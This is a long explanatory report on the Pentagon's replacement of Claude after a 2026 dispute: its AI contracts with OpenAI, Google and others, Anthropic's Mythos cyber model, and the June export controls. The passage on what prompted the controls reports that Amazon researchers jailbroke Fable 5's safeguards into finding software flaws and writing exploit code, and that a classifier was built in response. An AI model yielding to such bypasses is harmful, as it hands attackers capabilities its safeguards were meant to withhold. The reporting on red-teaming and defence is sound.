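The investor Michael Burry saw the six-month phase-out as proof that the military needed Claude. He argued that Palantir's software with other models was not an adequate substitute, and that "the stickiness is Claude’s tech, not Palantir’s". He had disclosed a bet against Palantir's shares, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed. Officials set the six-month period before the work began, so it reflects how hard they expected the change to be. The Pentagon has since dropped Claude and expanded its commitment to Palantir, which goes against Burry's comparison of the two companies.

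Ordinary bureaucracy explains at least some of the delay. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies' second memo. An outsider can't tell how much of the remaining time was due to Claude without knowing how long the Pentagon usually takes to remove widely used software when a replacement is available. If it usually takes seven months, the length of this exit is not evidence that the military was especially dependent on Claude.

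The war is another possible reason. Commanders might keep a familiar tool during a campaign even if they had an equally good substitute, because staff make more mistakes while learning a new one. In that case, the Pentagon's records would show replacements that had passed their tests but went unused until the fighting eased. If the military depended on Claude, the records would instead show substitutes failing those tests, or exemptions for tasks only Claude could do.

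This is why the date of Maven's changeover matters. Stanley expected the move to start after mid-April at the earliest, and Michael said in September that Maven had moved months before. If both were right, the change took about three months at most, and one of the systems most important to the war was among the first to switch. Neither deep dependence nor wartime caution would easily explain that. If the BBC's sources were right, Maven was among the last to switch, which would fit both explanations.

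The Pentagon stopped using Claude, its only established classified model, a little over seven months after Trump's order and during a war, which showed that it was not locked in. A senior official had warned in February that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, while Michael predicted in March that disruption would be minimal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. The public evidence so far is closer to Michael's forecast, but it comes mainly from Michael and Palantir, and the Pentagon might keep any failures on classified networks secret.

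However, the military was replacing Claude under unusually favourable conditions. The installed copies kept working throughout, and Amodei said in March that Anthropic and the Pentagon had discussed plans for the change. The episode therefore shows how difficult a planned exit is with some help from the supplier. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, the military would have entered the Iran war with no established model on its classified networks and only one newly approved rival.

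Removing a model should be easier next time. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever lab had made it. Sankar says that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and that the people who build its AI applications choose among them. The Pentagon also uses models with public weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which it can run on its own servers without the developer's continuing consent. A dispute with any one of these suppliers would leave the others in place. But Palantir has no such rivals inside Maven, and replacing it would take more work as the military uses more models through Palantir's software.

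## The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and others

The Pentagon planned to offer its staff models from several labs before its dispute with Anthropic became public. But it relied on Claude alone for classified work until February 2026, and on Google's Gemini alone for its main unclassified AI service until the end of August. The agreements it signed in 2026 were meant to end its reliance on a single lab in both areas.

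### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general AI service for its three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. At launch, the Pentagon called Gemini the first of several frontier models on the service and offered staff free training (War Department, 2025). Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

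Grok and ChatGPT launched later than the early publicity suggested. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that Grok had joined the service just before Christmas and that the Pentagon was deploying ChatGPT. But Lopez, writing for the department's own news service in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, dates both launches to 31 August. Breaking Defense probably treated announcements as launches. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

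The Pentagon uses these chatbots mostly for office work. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists ChatGPT's uses as summarising policy, drafting procurement papers, and writing reports and compliance checklists. The Pentagon suggests Grok for market research by purchasing staff and for managing supply chains. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users told reporters that Gemini was good at memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted it could do much more. Others worried about accuracy, because the service checks Gemini's answers against stored Google search results, which can be wrong.

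The Pentagon's count of GenAI.mil users rose from 1.1 million in February to 1.3 million in May and 1.7 million in August. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that he counted roughly 500,000 people who use the platform almost every day. That is about one in six of the people who could use it, and a better measure of dependence than the 1.7 million, which includes anyone who has logged in once.

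The official figures do not always agree. Mazol gave his total on 22 September, but two days later *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number for a single week. Mazol may have been repeating the August total. Even then, the weekly figure could be right only if hundreds of thousands of people had joined within weeks and nearly everyone who had ever used the service had returned that week. The higher figure may count something other than individual people.

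### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from OpenAI's post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes selected clauses and defends them. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready.

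The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a permission Anthropic had refused to give without two exceptions. OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, and a third against automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. The disagreement is over whether the rest of the contract protects these limits.

The Pentagon may not use the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law bans autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, and a weapon can comply with the Pentagon's own directive while choosing its own targets, so such a weapon could fall outside the prohibition. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only decisions that already need a person's approval. The contract also requires testing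 before anyone uses AI in autonomous weapons, which the directive already required.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", and it barred domestic law enforcement except where the law allows the military to take part. It also listed the laws that intelligence work must follow, including the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies. But it did not clearly prohibit the practice that worried Anthropic most, which was the government buying location records and browsing histories. Such purchases are lawful, and a lawyer could argue that data on open sale is not "private" or that monitoring under any rule at all is not "unconstrained".

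OpenAI and the Pentagon added to this part of the contract on 2 March, three days after the deal. The new text bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The new clause is a real change because it explicitly covers purchased data and rules out a use that the law allows. But it does not prohibit unintended surveillance. An analyst who asked about a foreign suspect and also received details about Americans, as Anthropic had feared, would not have broken the clause. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its contracts permit such incidental collection.

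OpenAI also announced on 2 March that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. The exclusion matters because these agencies include the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had looked up Americans in purchased phone data. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" this exclusion but does not include it in the contract language it quotes, so it may be an assurance rather than a contract term.

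### Controls outside the wording

OpenAI relies on technical limits as well as the contract. It hosts the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those inside a drone). The company argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on board. The argument holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates.

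The company also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It says it can run and update this software itself and use it to check that the Pentagon respects the limits. Anthropic has no such power over Claude Gov, so OpenAI's complaint that other labs "relied on usage policies" in classified work is a fair description of that product.

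It is odd that the Pentagon accepted this. The Pentagon said it excluded Anthropic because it feared that a supplier might alter a model or block a lawful use, yet OpenAI claims more power to do both. Either the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or OpenAI's "full discretion" is narrower in practice than the post suggests. The June presidential memo against unapproved changes to military models may have narrowed that discretion further.

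OpenAI sends engineers with security clearances to work with the military and says cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". They could notice a prohibited use that a distant supplier would miss, but the published terms do not give them the right to read prompts or stop an operation. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

### Do the terms only restate the law?

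Many people were suspicious of the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI because the Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic's limits. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes critics asking which side had given way. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 read the first published clauses closely and concluded that OpenAI had committed to "not-quite prohibiting" the uses it named. Warren objected more broadly that any standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to abuses, since the law has so many gaps.

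OpenAI says that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive by date, 25 January 2023, but only for the testing requirement. The prohibition itself refers to whatever "Department policy" requires, with no date. The surveillance clauses cite legal authorities by name, including Executive Order 12333, which a president can amend alone. Another clause in the contract may tie all of these rules to their current versions, but OpenAI has not published one.

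The critics are right that the weapons clause adds little to existing policy. They were mostly right about surveillance until 2 March, but much less so afterwards, because the amendment forbids something the law allows. They also leave out the cloud hosting and the safety stack, which no law requires. Only OpenAI and the Pentagon can check how well those work.

The amendment also makes the failure of Anthropic's talks harder to explain. Michael says Anthropic's objection to the bulk collection of public data was a sticking point, yet within days the Pentagon gave OpenAI a restriction on purchased data. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms, opposed Anthropic's designation, and does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Warren has asked whether the Pentagon offered any other company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic.

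### Google's looser terms

eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reported that Google amended its existing Pentagon agreement in late April to bring Gemini onto classified networks. The full contract is classified, and most of the known details come from an anonymous source who spoke to the news site The Information.

The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the contract adds that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and the selection of their targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". Because it mentions target selection, Google's clause covers more than OpenAI's weapons clause. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the contract does not define appropriate oversight.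 The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case the contract would allow domestic mass surveillance under human supervision.

Google also gave up more technical control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept control of its own. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cited a source who told The Information that Google has no veto over how the government uses the model. Alex Turner, a researcher at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the contract as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it still holds that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

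Google seems to apply its ethical limits mainly by choosing which projects to take on. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, although it had advanced in the competition. It told the government it lacked resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google will therefore sell a general model with few conditions but may decline to build a particular weapon. The Pentagon or another contractor could still use the model to help build one.

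### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, so it contributes Grok. The approvals cover secret networks and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

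The companies on the list do different jobs, so each job has fewer suppliers than the length of the list suggests. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply proprietary frontier models. Reflection, a young Nvidia-backed company, is meant to supply open ones, but Warren noted in July that it had yet to release any model publicly. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI systems run on and also publishes open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide hosting, and Google also provides it.

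A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the eight companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the department did not announce prices or starting dates. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the military had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools and that the new agreements extended their use to everyday operations.

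| Company | What it supplies | Permitted use | Known limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models | All lawful purposes | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Models and hosting | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request, reportedly |
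| SpaceX (xAI) | Models | All lawful purposes | | |
| Nvidia | Chips and open models | Lawful operational use | | |
| Reflection | Open models | Lawful operational use | | |
| Microsoft | Hosting | Lawful operational use | | |
| Amazon Web Services | Hosting | Lawful operational use | | |
| Oracle | Hosting | Lawful operational use | | |

The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from the Pentagon's announcement, and the clauses in the companies' agreements may differ. The reports about Google make it unlikely that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, although The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed they had. In July Warren asked the Pentagon for the full text of all eight agreements, how they differed, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. She complained that the Pentagon had given Congress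 no details beyond the permission for lawful use.

### Staff, users and later contract terms

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). The Next Web counted more than 580, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories argued that contract limits would not help, because Google cannot see how Gemini is used on a classified network. They wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about the talks, according to the text Bloomberg obtained (*Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google confirmed the deal a day later.

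Protest had worked better in 2018, when roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, for which Google analysed drone video. The company let the contract expire, and Palantir took over the work. Employees seem to have lost influence since then, although the 2018 petition had about seven times as many signatures and concerned a contract worth only a few million dollars. Refusing in 2026 would also have exposed Google to the kind of retaliation that Anthropic was then fighting in court.

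OpenAI's customers reacted faster than Google's management. Built In reported that the number of people removing ChatGPT from their devices rose by nearly 300 per cent in the days after the announcement. The increase shows anger, but the number of customers OpenAI lost can't be calculated from it without the usual daily number of removals, and some of them may have come back. OpenAI amended its contract within days and presented the change as a clarification of its principles. The timing suggests that the criticism made it act sooner.

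Later changes have come from the government. On 20 October the Pentagon issued standard contract language for buying language models, to enforce Trump's order against "woke AI", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The White House rules behind it may require a company that resells another lab's model to disclose the filters and instructions it adds. They also let an agency terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a model that breaks the rules. The rules do not bind national security systems, so they probably matter more for GenAI.mil than for classified work.

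### Do several suppliers reduce dependence?

Michael told CNBC on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In September he added a reason unrelated to Anthropic's conduct, according to Vincent. The lead among the labs can change every month, perhaps every week, so a military with one supplier may find that its lab has fallen behind. Having several suppliers helps with both problems, because officials can turn to another lab if one refuses a contract or produces a weak model. It also gives each lab less power to insist on its own terms. Some officials reportedly hoped that the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its limits.

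The protection came late for unclassified work. If Google had withdrawn Gemini in July 2026, GenAI.mil would have had no frontier model for its well over a million registered users, even though Michael had already called such reliance irresponsible. The addition of ChatGPT and Grok has since reduced that risk, but switching would still take effort because each product stores work in its own way. Staff can build custom assistants in ChatGPT and reusable "playbooks" in Grok, and neither would probably work in the other product without changes. One defence official quoted by BGR called the service "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

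OpenAI's arrangement may make a sudden break more dangerous. The installed copies of Claude kept running after the government fell out with Anthropic, but OpenAI says it operates and updates the safety software around its models itself. If so, the Pentagon might need OpenAI's cooperation to keep ChatGPT running on classified networks, or at least to run it with the same safeguards.

The Pentagon has fewer cloud suppliers than model suppliers. The four large ones, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, already shared its $9 billion cloud contract from December 2022, so the May agreements added no new host. Four is still a reasonable number, but a model can move between clouds only if the lab permits it and the new cloud has the right clearance. Google supplies both models and cloud hosting, so the Pentagon would lose both in a dispute with it.

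The supply of chips is more concentrated. Google designs its own, but most other labs depend heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia also finances Reflection, so the open models meant to free the Pentagon from proprietary labs come partly from Nvidia and a start-up it backs. Nvidia has no obvious reason to cut off the military. A shortage of chips and data centres is the more likely problem, and it would affect every model at once. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the growth of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and that the whole industry has the same problem. He wants staff to use smaller models when they are good enough.

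The Pentagon has fewer alternatives to integrators such as Palantir than to the labs. More than 100,000 personnel use Palantir's Maven, according to Harper, and they reach ChatGPT and Grok through Palantir's software. Adding a third or fourth lab to Maven makes each lab easier to replace but makes Palantir harder to replace. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon is building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", but so far it has pursued that aim mostly with the labs.

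The labs would lose little money by leaving. Google's Pentagon AI award is worth up to $200 million, less than a thousandth of its cloud business's $240 billion backlog of signed orders. Labs have more reason to worry that the government might harm their other business. Google could lose its share of the military cloud contract, and any of these companies could face a designation like Anthropic's. Having several suppliers makes that threat more credible, because the Pentagon can now punish one lab and keep working with the others.

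## Claude Mythos: a cyber model the government both used and restricted

Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon only where their models can do the same work. On 7 April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In June, Anthropic still expected other labs to take six to twelve months to match the model. Officials who had broken with Anthropic still wanted access to it. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict the model's successors.

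### What a flaw-finding model is worth

Some software flaws let an outsider take control of a machine, read its data or stop it working. Banks, power grids and telephone networks rely heavily on the same operating systems, browsers and open-source code, so a flaw in one popular program can expose thousands of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it notes that the figure is hard to estimate.

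Many flaws used to go unnoticed for years because few people had the skill to find them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have since fixed both.

A bank that runs such a model on its own software can fix a flaw before a criminal finds it, but a criminal with the same model might find it first. It therefore matters who gets the model early and how long fixes take to install.

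### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. It named eleven of the organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The others build or maintain software that many organisations depend on.

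Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and testing their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Partners reached the model online, through Anthropic or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so Anthropic could cut off their access. It cannot do this with an installed copy of Claude Gov.

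By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders could not check most of the partners' totals, because the industry usually keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days while developers fix it.

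Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

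The flaws the model reported were usually real, but often less serious than it rated them. Repairs lagged far behind discoveries, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The count came early in the 90-day period, so the final share of flaws repaired was probably higher. Even so, a government that buys access to such a model gets little protection unless there are enough engineers to fix the flaws it finds.

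The best outside evidence of the model's capability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. The institute does not sell the model, so its result is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own tests. A simulation may still be easier than a real network with staff watching for intruders.

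### Agencies that wanted Mythos

By mid-April the White House was discussing the use of Mythos in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA) already had the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

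The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, did not have access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, was reportedly evaluating it. In May, Defense One (2026) reported that the government had drafted policies to let agencies use Mythos. Business Today (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Pentagon was deploying Mythos through Glasswing while phasing out Anthropic's other products.

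Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but Michael confirmed the government's interest. On 1 May he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. His reason, quoted in Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*, was that the model was particularly good at finding and patching flaws, so the government had to harden its networks. Later that month he said the Pentagon would still not use Anthropic as a vendor, MeriTalk reported.

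The two issues are arguably separate. The contract dispute was about whether a supplier could limit military operations. A team searching its own software for flaws does not need permission to conduct surveillance or fire weapons. If Anthropic withdrew the model, the search would stop without causing any operation to fail. The Pentagon would also face attackers with similar models whether or not it bought from Anthropic.

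But a model that inspects military software may see its code and list its weaknesses. An official who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would have good reason to keep the code and the list away from the company's models. The risk would be smaller if the NSA ran the model on its own servers, but how the NSA runs it is not public.

Despite limits on access, unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is weak evidence of how serious the breach was.

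### Executive Order 14409

Trump first considered a much stricter order, which according to The Next Web would have required a 90-day government review before a lab released a frontier model. He rejected it on 21 May, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI, and signed a voluntary version on 2 June.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a process for working with the labs:

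1. A lab may ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The lab and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The order also directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, is to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. Coordinating the distribution of fixes addresses the bottleneck that Glasswing exposed.

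The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a lab could therefore decline to take part, and that the order does not define a covered model or provide new funding. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies might still come to feel obliged to take part.

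The NSA has several interests in these decisions. It reportedly used Mythos and now sets the threshold for covered models. It also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it could benefit if some flaws went unfixed. Its cyber expertise is a good reason to involve it, but a civilian tester such as CAISI would have fewer conflicting interests.

### June 2026 day by day

- **2 June:** Trump signed the order. On the same day Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
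- **5 June:** Trump signed a memorandum that directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on general sale.
- **12 June:** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.
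- **13–15 June:** Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, and dozens of security executives signed a letter criticising it. Hegseth posted that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company.
- **18 June:** A letter to the Commerce Department from members of Congress, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), warned of the precedent for other AI developers.
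- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
- **26 June:** Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

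Anthropic disabled Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks. Few agencies or companies could have come to rely on it in three days, so the order disrupted their work less than it would have a year later. Anthropic said its other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview.

### The weakness that prompted the order

Lutnick's first letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic says the government acted after seeing a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

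Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's tests, weaker public models found the same flaws, and every model could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic says it sets its safeguards to block many harmless requests so that a small bypass exposes only routine work. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities.

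The security executives took a similar view. One signatory, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software security company Veracode, told Roytburg (*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026) that the normal response is to tell the company and let it fix the weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Few models could stay on sale if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing them.

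The government's stronger argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a user who defeated all the safeguards could obtain abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely. A small bypass might lead researchers to a larger one. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a general release at this level, and it released Fable 5 a week later. The company says it had doubled its safeguards team in the month before the launch and that the US government had helped test the safeguards, but officials could reasonably ask what had changed in a week.

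Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI does such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. CAISI's findings would be better evidence than either account.

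Amazon also had mixed interests, since it has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and sells rival models. But its researchers may simply have been alarmed by what they found.

### The legal power

The order was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it require a licence when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter included a threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026).

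If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, export law may treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order applied this rule to foreign users in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

It is much less clear whether a conversation with a model is an export at all. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

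The department could reply that answers can reveal a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out the machine-readable version of an ordinary program, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code.

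The order is also weak because it is so broad. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to every foreign national. Restricting access by nationality is also a poor response to the jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same technique. It better suits a second concern, reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Even so, an order limited to those partners would have addressed that concern.

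The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued. A court may therefore never need to decide these questions, but the department can still claim the same power over another lab.

### Why Anthropic could not filter users

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An ordinary online account may hold an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States and cut off Americans abroad.

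The legal definition excludes lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would have needed to check some users' immigration status as well as their passports. A business customer may also give many employees access through one connection, or build Claude into its own product, so Anthropic may not know who is using the model. Collecting and checking documents for so many users would have taken far longer than an evening.

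The 26 June letter avoided the problem by approving organisations by name. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to each institution on the list, and the letter exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. This approach worked for Mythos 5, a restricted cyber model, but not for Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public.

### What the two sides agreed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the request to an older model. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, so customers bear part of the burden of the settlement.

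Lutnick wrote in his 26 June letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The 30 June letter included further commitments by Anthropic to look for and report security risks, and to disclose malicious activity involving either model, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

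Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research, and work with other labs on a voluntary standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with CAISI, but that earlier work had not come with a threat to remove Anthropic's products from the market.

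Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called the outcome constructive but asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier labs. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear legal process. Asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Labs may find it hard to treat the June framework as voluntary after that answer.

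### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI gave up some control over its releases without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that a lab, evidently OpenAI, limited its release at the government's request and called this a short-term step. Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable. Officials therefore had similar influence over both labs' releases that day, although only Anthropic had faced a legal threat.

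OpenAI later restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra under its own safety rules. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests.

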